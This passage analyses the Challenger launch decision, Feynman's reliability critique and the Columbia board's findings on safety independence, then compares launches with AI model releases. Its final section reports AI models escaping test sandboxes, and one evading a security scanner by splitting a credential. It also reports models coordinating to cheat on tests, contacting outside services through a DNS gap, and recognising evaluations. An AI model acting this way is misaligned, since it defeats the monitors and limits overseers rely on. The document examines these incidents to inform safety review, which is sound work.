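Their main objection is that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph because they did not have the data. The engineers knew the joint temperature for only two launches, 53 degrees for 51-C and 75 for 61-A. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed information that might help explain the damage, including the air temperature at each launch, but he received none of it.

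The air temperatures alone would not have been enough. The air was 64 degrees when 51-C took off, but engineers calculated that its O-rings were 11 degrees colder because the shuttle had been standing in the cold for days. To calculate O-ring temperatures for every flight, they would have needed to know how long each shuttle had been on the pad and how the weather had changed, and nobody had suspected before 51-C that temperature mattered.

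Robison and colleagues also say that Tufte misunderstood the problem. His score combines erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers were worried that a cold ring would not seal at all. The soot on the two flights was evidence of how well the rings had sealed. On 51-C it was black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the two joints. On 61-A it was light grey and covered 30 to 40 degrees. More gas had got past the colder rings, as Thompson's test would suggest.

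This reply clarifies what the engineers were arguing, but it also shows that the flight record gave them little support. The full list of flights has blow-by soot at 53 and 75 degrees, but none on the three cold flights in between, at 57, 58 and 63. Nearly all the statistical evidence for a temperature effect comes from erosion, so a complete graph of blow-by, which was what the engineers feared, would have persuaded hardly anyone.

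But the engineers also had results from the four test motors, which had fired with their O-rings at between 47 and 50 degrees, and the rings had held. Tufte dismisses these firings as almost irrelevant because the motors never left the ground. Robison and colleagues disagree, arguing that a motor strapped down on its side bounces and strains its joints for the full two minutes of burning, whereas in flight the main stress lasts only seconds. If they are right, the tests were evidence that a joint could work below 53 degrees.

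The engineers answered that flight experience should count for more than tests. According to Robison and colleagues, they knew the joint was faulty and did not want to fly it in conditions far outside those it had survived, but they did not know what caused blow-by and were not claiming to have proved that cold did. Privately, they thought the shuttle should not fly at any temperature until the joint was fixed. But NASA had decided in August to keep flying during the redesign, and they felt unable to reopen that question. They therefore proposed the temperature of the coldest previous launch, 53 degrees, as their limit, even though that flight had gone so badly.

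This argument for caution needs no graph, because a forecast in the twenties was far below the temperature of any previous launch, whatever had happened at 75 degrees. Tufte also calls the launch completely outside the data from the previous 24 flights. Mulloy and Hardy were hard to persuade because they wanted evidence of harm, and the engineers could mostly show only that the effects of such cold were unknown.

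One criticism of Tufte seems to be wrong. Robison and colleagues say he mixed up two kinds of temperature, using O-ring temperatures for 51-C and 61-A and air temperatures for the rest. But the Commission's graph of the seven damaged flights has the same figures on an axis labelled as calculated joint temperature. Hancock (2020), in *Case Study*, likewise describes the temperatures in Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's data as joint temperatures. Somebody had evidently calculated the joint temperatures by the time the Commission reported. During its inquiry, the Commission also received a chart with the temperature and damage for every flight, but the flights were in date order, which made the pattern very hard to see.

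The data existed or could have been worked out, but the engineers could not have assembled them in the hour or so they had to prepare. Tufte's criticism is fairer when applied to the two organisations' work over the preceding year than to the people who made the charts that evening.

### Feynman on margins and probabilities

Feynman (1986) began *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, by noting how widely opinions differed on the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

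Feynman looked for the basis of the lower figure and found little. Earlier solid rockets had a much worse record, with 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fair for a mature design, and that great care might improve this to somewhat better than 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

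The engineers did not all agree. Feynman reported that engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011, which supports the more pessimistic estimates.

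Feynman's other argument was about the margin that managers saw in the eroded rings. Mulloy told the Commission that a ring could survive more erosion than the worst seen in a field joint, by "a factor of two and a half". For flight 51-C, officials had cited a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail.

Feynman thought this misused the term "safety factor." Suppose engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load without any beam cracking. The extra strength is a safety factor for unforeseen loads or flaws. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor left, even if it still stands. Its design has failed, and nobody knows how deep the next crack will go. The O-rings were supposed to come back without any erosion. "Erosion was a clue that something was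 wrong," Feynman wrote, and nobody could infer safety from it.

A margin would have meant more if engineers could have predicted the erosion. Thiokol had a formula, but Feynman found that it was a curve fitted to test results, some twice as high as the curve and some half as high. That error alone meant that erosion twice as deep as predicted was to be expected. The formula also assumed that the strength of the gas jet was known, but that strength depended on holes in the putty that nobody could predict. And the formula did not cover a ring failing by letting gas past without much erosion, as happened on flight 61-A.

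The managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss and their confidence in the margin reinforced each other. People who believe a loss is that unlikely tend to see an eroded ring as proof of a robust design. To make an explicit calculation, the managers would have had to state how likely each step towards a failure was. In 1988 the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, which advised NASA after the accident, used the O-rings as a worked example of this kind of risk assessment.

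### What a better analysis could have changed

A graph of all the flights would have answered the most effective objection to Boisjoly's argument, that soot had also appeared at 75 degrees. It would also have given Lund stronger evidence than a single cold flight when Mulloy questioned his logic. The logistic model would have been an even bigger problem for anyone who relied on past experience, because it predicted damage to about five of the six primary rings, and no earlier flight had damage to more than two. Thiokol's managers could hardly have called that a small step beyond what they had already accepted.

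Tufte is nevertheless too confident that a graph of damage would have stopped the launch. Thiokol's managers already accepted that colder rings would seal more slowly. They relied on the margin against erosion and on the secondary ring, and the graph would not have shown that either would fail. Mulloy could have replied, correctly, that every damaged field joint so far had held. The estimate of a 13 per cent risk of catastrophe would have countered that argument, but three statisticians published it three years after the launch, and it was weakest on how the secondary ring would behave.

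The same analysis would also have raised the question of whether waiting for the afternoon was enough, which nobody on the call wanted to settle that night. It was not enough if the risk at 60 degrees was still about 2 per cent, because at that rate the 15 launches NASA had scheduled for 1986 would have carried about a one in four chance of losing a shuttle.

Engineers should have done this work in the autumn of 1985, after Boisjoly asked for the temperatures. By the end of November, inspectors had results from 22 flights. The three coldest, at 53, 57 and 63 degrees, all had damage, compared with three of the other 19. Engineers could have used those results to propose a minimum joint temperature as a launch commit criterion. Mulloy could not then have complained about a new limit on the eve of a launch, and the launch team would only have had to check the temperature against the limit.

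## The Columbia board's view: safety staff without independent power

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 with seven people aboard. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the external tank and struck the front edge of the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*, the foam breached the wing's heat protection. During re-entry on 1 February, superheated air entered the wing and melted its aluminium structure until the wing failed. Columbia broke up about 16 minutes before it was due to land, in conditions the crew could not have survived.

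Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, chaired the 13-member board. It gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident. In its main report, *Report Volume I* (2003), the board argued that the faults behind the Challenger accident remained, and in particular that the people responsible for safety still depended on the programme they were supposed to check.

### Twenty-two years of foam loss

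The shuttle's designers did not expect debris from the tank to hit the orbiter, and the design specifications prohibited it. Yet foam may have come off the tank on every mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the left bipod ramp on 10 per cent of the flights that left visible evidence. The ramp was a wedge of foam over one of the fittings that joined the tank to the orbiter.

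Managers had always expected to replace some of the orbiter's fragile heat-resistant tiles after each flight, and had budgeted for it. Foam damage to the tiles seemed similar to the damage they expected, so they treated it as a maintenance problem. They came to class it as "in-family", meaning within past experience. NASA had introduced the term after Challenger so that unfamiliar, "out-of-family" problems would get more attention, but it also led people to pay less attention to familiar ones.

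In October 2002, on flight STS-112, a large piece of foam broke off the bipod ramp and damaged the ring that attached one of the boosters to the tank. It was the first known loss from the ramp in ten years. Managers had logged the earlier losses as in-flight anomalies, but this time they assigned only an "action", a lower status. They set the deadline for after the next flight, STS-113, and then postponed it until after Columbia's. At the readiness review for STS-113, the manager of the tank project restated old assessments and nobody challenged him. Nobody discussed the strike at Columbia's review. After foam hit Columbia, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked about the reasons for flying STS-113, which she called "lousy" in an email.

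This is very close to the sequence Vaughan described for the O-rings, and the board adopted her term for it. But the board had consulted Vaughan, so its agreement does not independently confirm her account. The board also overstated the similarity between the O-ring and foam histories. It wrote that NASA had lowered the booster joint's criticality grade before Challenger, but the formal grade was raised in 1982 and stayed there. Booster engineers had also written a series of increasingly worried memos before Challenger, and investigators found nothing similar about foam.

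### Present but silent

Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia accident. In both cases NASA kept flying with a known fault, and managers then judged an unusually bad instance of it acceptable even though engineers were worried.

The board thought most accident investigations stop too early. Investigators find the part that broke and the person closest to it, and the organisation then repairs the part and replaces or retrains the person. The board still held individuals accountable, but it wanted to know why different managers had repeated the pattern 17 years after Challenger. It concluded that NASA had made many of the changes the Rogers Commission asked for, and that managers had then undone them under pressure to save money.

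The two accidents differ most clearly in whether safety staff were present. In 1986 nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference with Thiokol. In 2003 safety representatives attended the meetings of the mission management team, the engineers supporting it and the group assessing the foam damage. When managers turned down engineers' requests for images of the wing, none of these representatives supported the engineers. The board found that they "simply listened and concurred".

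Including safety staff in meetings was therefore not enough. The board attributed their silence to a lack of independent expertise and funding. A safety engineer who cannot run a separate analysis has to either approve the programme's work or argue against people who almost always know more. NASA's managers believed that they had a strong safety culture, and they told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble.

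### The safety office after 1986

NASA created its new safety office in July 1986, a month after the Rogers Commission reported. In the board's view, the office never had the direct authority over safety that the Commission had recommended. The office set policy and gave advice, while the safety staff at the field centres still depended on the centres and programmes for funding.

In *Space Program Safety* (1990), the General Accounting Office, which works for Congress, examined how NASA funded its centres' safety organisations. They had about $124 million to spend that year, and more than 90 per cent of it came from the projects they oversaw or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. The safety director at Johnson had warned headquarters that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity". Officials at Johnson said that the space station's project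 office had given safety work far too little money and then refused a request for more.

The auditors recommended that the headquarters safety office control the whole safety budget. NASA refused because project managers were accountable for every aspect of their projects, including safety, and might start to regard safety as someone else's job if someone else paid for it. NASA also thought it was healthy for safety staff to have to defend their funding requests. Safety managers at the Goddard centre agreed and said they had never had trouble getting funds. The auditors replied that someone above the project should decide how to divide money between the project and its overseers.

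GAO found that the funding arrangement could make the safety programme less effective, but found no case in which it had. The board made the audit sound harsher than it was. It quoted the auditors as concluding that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization", but in the audit that sentence summarises the Rogers Commission's view of NASA as it was before 1986.

Five years later NASA was under pressure to cut costs and asked a team of outsiders, chaired by former Johnson director Chris Kraft, how to run the shuttle more cheaply. NASA's *Report of the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team* (1995) described the shuttle as "a mature and reliable system", about as safe as current technology allowed. Kraft's team complained that, under a "safety shield" philosophy that had developed since Challenger, managers and engineers avoided any decision that involved risk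 because they feared persecution if it went wrong. The team said a large, parallel safety organisation had grown up as a result, and it wanted NASA to shrink that organisation "without reducing safety".

Some evidence from the 1990s suggests that NASA had improved since Challenger. For GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), auditors observed launch decisions, interviewed managers and engineers, and surveyed NASA officials. They concluded that the programme's culture encouraged people to raise safety concerns and to take unresolved ones higher. This conclusion partly reflects what managers thought of their own openness. But the auditors also compared NASA's handling of a new booster joint problem in 1995 with what had happened before Challenger, and found that NASA had been much more open. GAO and the Columbia board could both be right, since the board thought that Challenger had taught managers to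 watch the boosters and main engines closely, which made foam easier to overlook.

The auditors also warned that NASA had to cut another $2.5 billion from the shuttle budget by 2000 and was about to hand daily operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, which Boeing and Lockheed Martin owned jointly. NASA moved from what it called oversight, in which its own staff inspected the work, towards "insight", in which they reviewed measurements and audited the contractor. It cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Congress had set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel examined the transition and judged that NASA's own safety organisation "remains independent of its line operations", but noted that the contractor's safety staff did not report independently.

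In 1999, after several close calls, NASA appointed another team to examine the shuttle's subsystems and maintenance. *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) was much more critical. It found that Marshall had cut its safety support contractors from 150 to 80 in 1995 and had stopped analysing trends in main engine problems. On flight STS-93, in 1999, a metal pin came loose in a main engine and ruptured the nozzle. Pins had come loose 19 times before without rupturing a nozzle, and the team thought that this record had led people to accept the risk. The flight also had 330 waivers of requirements for critical parts, some dating back to 1988. Managers at the readiness review did not hear about waivers that had already been approved.

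The team wanted safety staff to be an independent oversight body again, not merely a "safety auditor". It wrote that their current degree of independence was "difficult to assess", because the reporting lines ran partly outside the shuttle programme and partly back into it. The board later reported this more strongly, as a finding that safety staff were not independent enough.

By 2003, one division chief at Johnson represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at critical points in the safety process. He organised the pre-launch safety review for headquarters while advising the programme on safety, so he was in effect assessing his own work. The shuttle's programme manager, who was responsible for its overall safety, had only one person on staff for safety. The programme decided how much safety work to buy from the centres. It was also flying with 3,233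 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years.

### Three organisations with better records

The board looked for organisations that ran dangerous technology and rarely had accidents. It chose three, each with a different way of keeping safety work independent.

Naval Reactors, run jointly by the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the nuclear reactors on American warships. By 2003 those ships had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The engineers in charge of its technical requirements are also responsible for safety. Programme managers, who have to consider cost and schedule, cannot change the requirements or approve exceptions to them. This avoids the problem NASA had raised in 1990, because safety is part of the engineers' own job rather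 than the job of a separate office checking their work.

Naval Reactors also seeks out disagreement. If nobody offers a minority opinion, its managers must critique the proposal themselves. Contractors submit formal written recommendations reviewed by other engineers, whereas NASA often relied on slides. The director serves for at least eight years. The organisation also records the reasoning behind every technical requirement, so newcomers can learn why a limit exists before they relax it. The board found that Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident since 1996, while NASA had no comparable training on its own accidents.

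The Navy began SUBSAFE, its programme to prevent submarines from flooding, two months after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. It restricted how deep each submarine could go until the submarine had been independently recertified. SUBSAFE grants few waivers. A programme manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from both the body with final authority over technical requirements and the body that verifies compliance. At NASA, by contrast, Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint without anyone else's approval.

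The third organisation, the Aerospace Corporation, is a government-funded research centre with about 2,200 technical staff. It checks the rockets that launch satellites for the US Air Force. Its engineers follow a rocket from the first design requirements until after the flight, and have their own laboratories and analysis tools. Before a launch, the corporation sends the Air Force a letter stating that it has independently verified that the vehicle is ready. The board considered the corporation free of schedule and cost pressure.

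The board credited this process with a large effect. It reported that 2.9 per cent of the Air Force's expendable rockets failed, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector.

These figures do not show how much of the difference was due to independence. They came from a briefing that the Aerospace Corporation, which had an interest in the result, gave at a 2002 forum. The two groups may have flown different rockets, and new designs fail more often than established ones. The Air Force may also have spent more on each launch, so some of the benefit may have come from extra testing that a well-funded internal team could also have done. The board did not say how many launches the percentages covered. One failure in 35 launches would give 2.9 per cent, and a second would double it. A fairer test would compare launches of the same rocket model with and without the corporation's verification.

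The shuttle's own record shows how little such comparisons prove. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by the end of Columbia's last mission, a rate of 1.8 per cent. By that crude measure the shuttle, whose safety staff were not independent, did better than the Air Force's independently verified rockets, but this doesn't show that NASA had the better system.

The Navy programmes present a similar difficulty. The board picked organisations that had succeeded and described what they had in common, without looking for others with the same structure that had failed. It acknowledged that the three differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission. The mechanisms are still worth having, whatever the accident rates show, because each addresses a specific fault that investigators had documented at NASA.

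### The three keys

In 2002, before Columbia's final flight, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed a stronger safety veto. The task force was studying how NASA could move more shuttle work to competing contractors, and it told NASA that the agency had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. Under the proposal, as described in *Shuttle shakeup eyed for cost, safety goals* (Covault, 2002), NASA, the main contractor and a safety organisation separate from both would each hold a "key", and no shuttle could be certified for flight until all three had turned theirs. According to Government Executive's *Alternate Trajectories* (2003), every contracting option in the final report included a new independent safety office.

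Members of the task force told Covault that Challenger would never have launched if contractors had had a vote, because a NASA manager had overruled Thiokol's strong objections. In fact, Thiokol already had something very like a vote in 1986, and its own managers withdrew the company's objections and approved the launch.

Requiring the safety organisation's consent to launch looks more promising. But to stop Challenger, safety staff would have needed to know about the O-rings, either from the teleconference or from following the damage over the years. They would also have needed the power to stop the launch after the readiness review, because nobody raised the forecast until 12 days later. On Columbia, the foam struck after launch, so safety staff could have prevented the accident only by refusing to let the shuttle fly until somebody had explained the foam loss on STS-112.

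The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the idea "not a perfect solution" without elaborating, but said that an independent safety function should be able to intervene after launch as well as before. Its recommendations also suggest a concern that a veto at the end of the process comes after years of decisions about what counts as a problem. The board wanted to change who made those decisions.

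### What the board recommended

The board considered grounding the shuttle, and it considered leaving the organisation alone and improving its procedures. It rejected both in favour of changing who controlled the technology. Three recommendations set out the new structure:

- **Recommendation 7.5-1:** NASA should establish an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and for all waivers to them. Headquarters should fund it directly, and it should have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.
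- **Recommendation 7.5-2:** The headquarters safety office should have direct authority over the entire shuttle safety organisation, and its own resources.
- **Recommendation 7.5-3:** NASA should reorganise the Space Shuttle Integration Office so that it could integrate every element of the shuttle. Until then it had handled everything except the orbiter, and no single office had been continuously responsible for the foam problem.

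The first of these is the most far-reaching. The new authority would set and maintain technical standards, and only it could waive them. It would analyse trends and risks, own the hazard reporting systems, and independently verify launch readiness. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which addresses what had gone wrong with the foam. After STS-112, the programme's managers had been free to downgrade the foam strike to an action item, and their own launch schedule depended on how it was classified.

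Taking that decision away from managers under schedule pressure would not guarantee a better one. The 1983 waiver for the booster joint had come from headquarters, outside the project. Independent engineers who shared the common view of foam might also have downgraded the strike. The board argued that safety experts with real authority would have tested how well the wing's leading edge withstood an impact, as the board itself did after the accident. Safety staff therefore need money and laboratories for testing at least as much as they need the power to veto decisions.

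The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA for a detailed plan for these changes before the shuttle flew again (recommendation 9.1-1), but did not expect NASA to complete them by then. Annual reports to Congress would follow. The board predicted that vigilance after an accident would "inevitably dissipate over time", and it wanted a structure that would still work once that happened.

Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House Committee on Science, said at the hearing published as *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) that NASA had been "trumpeting changes in its safety organization" that did not seem to address the problems the board had identified. The safety organization NASA eventually built went through several versions.

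### Two theories of accidents

The board drew on two theories about dangerous technology. According to high-reliability theory, a well-designed and well-managed organisation can compensate for people's mistakes and so avoid catastrophe. According to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, when a technology and the organisation running it are complex enough, their parts will interact in ways nobody foresaw and cause some accidents, however hard people try to prevent them.

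The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought neither high-reliability theory nor normal accident theory entirely fitted the accident, but it used both. It took its picture of a good safety culture from high-reliability theory, partly because people who regard accidents as inevitable may accept risks they could have removed. It took from normal accident theory the warning that redundant checks make an organisation more complex, and that complexity can itself cause failures. The board wrote that NASA had to realise that "additional protective layers are not always the best choice".

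Everyone responsible had to sign off at the readiness reviews, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this in effect made no one accountable. Each signatory could assume that somebody else had examined the weak point. People also took the many panels and procedures added after Challenger as evidence that the shuttle was safe. A new safety body could have the same effect if engineers began to relax because another group would check their work. Reorganising is also risky, because old and new ways of working compete for a time, and records and experience get lost.

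This partly conflicts with recommendation 7.5-1, which would create a new authority. The conflict is only partial because much of the recommendation transfers existing power instead of adding to it. If only one body can waive a requirement, there are fewer places where a standard can slip, and it is clear who let it slip. But the authority would also verify launch readiness, which adds another check to a chain that already had several. The board did not explain how NASA could tell whether an extra check was catching errors or only making the people before it less careful.

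## Is a model release enough like a launch?

The lessons of Challenger apply to AI only if a release decision resembles the launch decision in the ways that mattered. In January 1986, NASA and Thiokol knew about damage to the booster joints that the design did not allow. They had a schedule to keep, engineers objected to the launch, and they took 24 launches without a loss as evidence that the next would be safe. AI developers are in a similar position in some respects, but models differ from rockets in ways that affect when a review should happen and how strict it should be.

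### What the two decisions have in common

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay from 2026, makes this comparison. Its main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff had used the model to debug the software that was evaluating it. The company disclosed this in the model's system card and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it, which it called "a risk we are actively monitoring". The essay argues that NASA treated O-ring erosion the same way, as a known problem it could accept.

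The essay cites no evidence that Opus 4.6 tampered with its own tests, so its case is more like the putty that could hide a faulty ring during a leak check than like a burnt ring. OpenAI's case was more like a burnt ring. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), models taking its cybersecurity tests set up a hidden message board in May and June, exchanged ways to cheat, and eventually broke out onto the internet. Staff took weeks to notice. They cleaned up the compromised system but missed a second breakout two days later, and they did not shut the models down until the Hugging Face break-in in July.

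Other developers had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* lists escapes from test environments at Anthropic and Meta. It also cites 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded in tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, most of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by pausing some of their training, whereas NASA kept flying despite O-ring erosion while Thiokol looked for a better joint. There is some evidence that standards are slipping. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic softened an earlier commitment to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities. But a company can loosen a promise for many reasons, so this alone does not establish normalization of deviance.

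Staff have objected too, though less specifically than Thiokol's engineers, who named a temperature for a particular launch. Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that an Anthropic researcher resigned on 8 September over the industry's approach to safety, and that many others publicly agreed. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that in October a former safety lead at OpenAI called for releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

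The Apollo essay also warns that each release without a catastrophe makes the next inadequate evaluation seem normal. A run of releases without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If every shuttle launch had carried a 1 in 100 risk of disaster, as NASA's working engineers believed, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 79 per cent. At a risk of 1 in 10, it would have been 8 per cent. AI developers have even less reason to rely on their record, because NASA flew much the same design each time, while a new frontier model can often do things that earlier ones could not.

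### How long outside testers get

Short testing periods are one sign of commercial pressure. In April, TechBriefly (2025) relayed complaints from eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. They said they now had "just days" for evaluations. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and found some worrying capabilities only after two months.

The blogger miclchen later collected the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. In the table, UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, CAISI is its American government counterpart, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

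| Model | Released | Time for outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not stated; OpenAI began recruiting experts about seven months before release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About two and a half months before release, inferred from the dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR: 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR: about a week |
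| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR: 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI: less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI: 8 days; CAISI: one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI: 3 working days; CAISI: one week |
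| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days |

The big drop in how long testers get access to a model came before 2025. Since September 2024, access periods have ranged from three working days to three weeks, with no clear trend. Developers often don't disclose the length, so the models with known figures may not be typical. Testers also may not spend the whole period testing, and the version they see may differ from the one the public gets.

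The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Of the models released since then, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received it on 10 July, 20 business days before its release on 7 August, but shared preliminary results on 1 August.

A short testing period can prevent a test from happening at all. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

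The testing time needed depends on the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, estimates that automated comparisons with an earlier model take days, and that testing for a specific dangerous skill takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. A week may be enough for a small improvement on a well-understood model, but it leaves little time to find unanticipated problems.

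The Apollo essay proposes a legal minimum of 60 business days for testing, about 12 weeks, which would increase with a model's capability. If developers kept releasing models only weeks apart, testers would often still be testing one model when the next was ready.

### Releasing in stages

Nobody can shut down a solid rocket booster once it is lit, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can start with a few users, restrict what the model does, correct it or withdraw it. Developers call this iterative deployment and argue that real use exposes problems that tests miss, so releasing a model gradually and fixing what goes wrong is safer than relying on one large review.

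OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods. When the company let some staff use it, the model did things that existing tests had not caught. In one task, staff told it to post the results only to Slack, but the task's own instructions called for a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the enclosure meant to cut it off from outside systems, and posted the results on GitHub. In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran.

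OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each action alone. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the misbehaviour that the safeguards missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

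This is a strong argument against relying on a single review before release. Running the old tests for another month would probably not have exposed these failures, because earlier models usually gave up when they met such barriers.

Staging works less well for sudden harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that being able to reverse a deployment mainly helps with risks that grow continuously. Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but others had seen the method in it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. No harm came of that, but instructions for a weapon could spread the same way.

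A staged release is in some ways more like Apollo's series of test flights than like a single shuttle launch. The Apollo essay praises NASA for setting criteria that each mission had to meet before the next could go ahead. NASA was sometimes more flexible, and sent Apollo 8 to the Moon when the lunar module for its original mission was late. But a developer should still decide in advance what result would stop it from giving more people access.

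The review before a small first release can be less strict than a launch review if such criteria are in place, because a mistake affects fewer people and the developer can often correct it. Without the criteria, developers can come to treat each stage that passes without obvious harm as a reason to move to the next, much as NASA treated each safe shuttle flight as a reason to keep flying with the O-rings.

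The government can also control the stages. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI's former safety lead objects to the whole approach, saying that the era of trial and error is over and that Silicon Valley's usual method could end in disaster (reported in קאהאן, 2026, *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*). This objection is persuasive for harm so severe that nobody would get a second attempt. For lesser failures, OpenAI's experience suggests that some trial and error in real use is unavoidable.

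### Published and stolen weights

The case for staging depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. If the developer publishes them, anyone can copy them, run the model without monitoring, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

Publishing the weights is therefore the step most like a launch, and it justifies a strict review. Testers should assume somebody will remove the safeguards. A developer can still get some of the benefits of staging by offering the model as a hosted service first and publishing the weights only once it knows more about how the model behaves.

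Theft has the same result, but no release review can prevent it because a thief can act before the review. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model that would be particularly dangerous in the hands of sophisticated attackers could do harm before any deployment if someone stole its weights during training. Developers therefore need to check their security before they train such a model.

### Harm before release

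The main danger to a shuttle's crew begins when the engines light, so a review shortly before launch can still prevent an accident. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a model can do harm long before its release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the August pause, states that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and its most advanced reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every training run and test in which a model could use tools. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

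On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

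OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot reported that work would resume once the company had validated its fixes and finished more adversarial testing. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the API that other companies use kept running. OpenAI stopped work on unreleased models but left its released ones in use, which suggests that release is not always the most dangerous moment.

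Testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that broke into Hugging Face had reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability. Longer testing is therefore safer only if the developer has first made sure it can contain the model.

Companies should therefore review models earlier than the release decision. A company that reviews its models only before release could pass every review and still cause an accident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI took a similar view in September, when it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

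### Models that can recognise a test

Unlike a booster, a model can pick up signs that it is being evaluated and behave better, or hide an ability, until it is in real use. Conditions on a test stand may differ from those in flight, but a booster does not behave differently because it is being tested.

Reading the model's written reasoning helps only up to a point. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning does not always reflect what drives a model's behaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

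Developers can also make tests more realistic, as OpenAI does when it replays records of past use with a new model. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), this improved OpenAI's estimates of how models would behave after release and made the models less likely to recognise that they were being tested.

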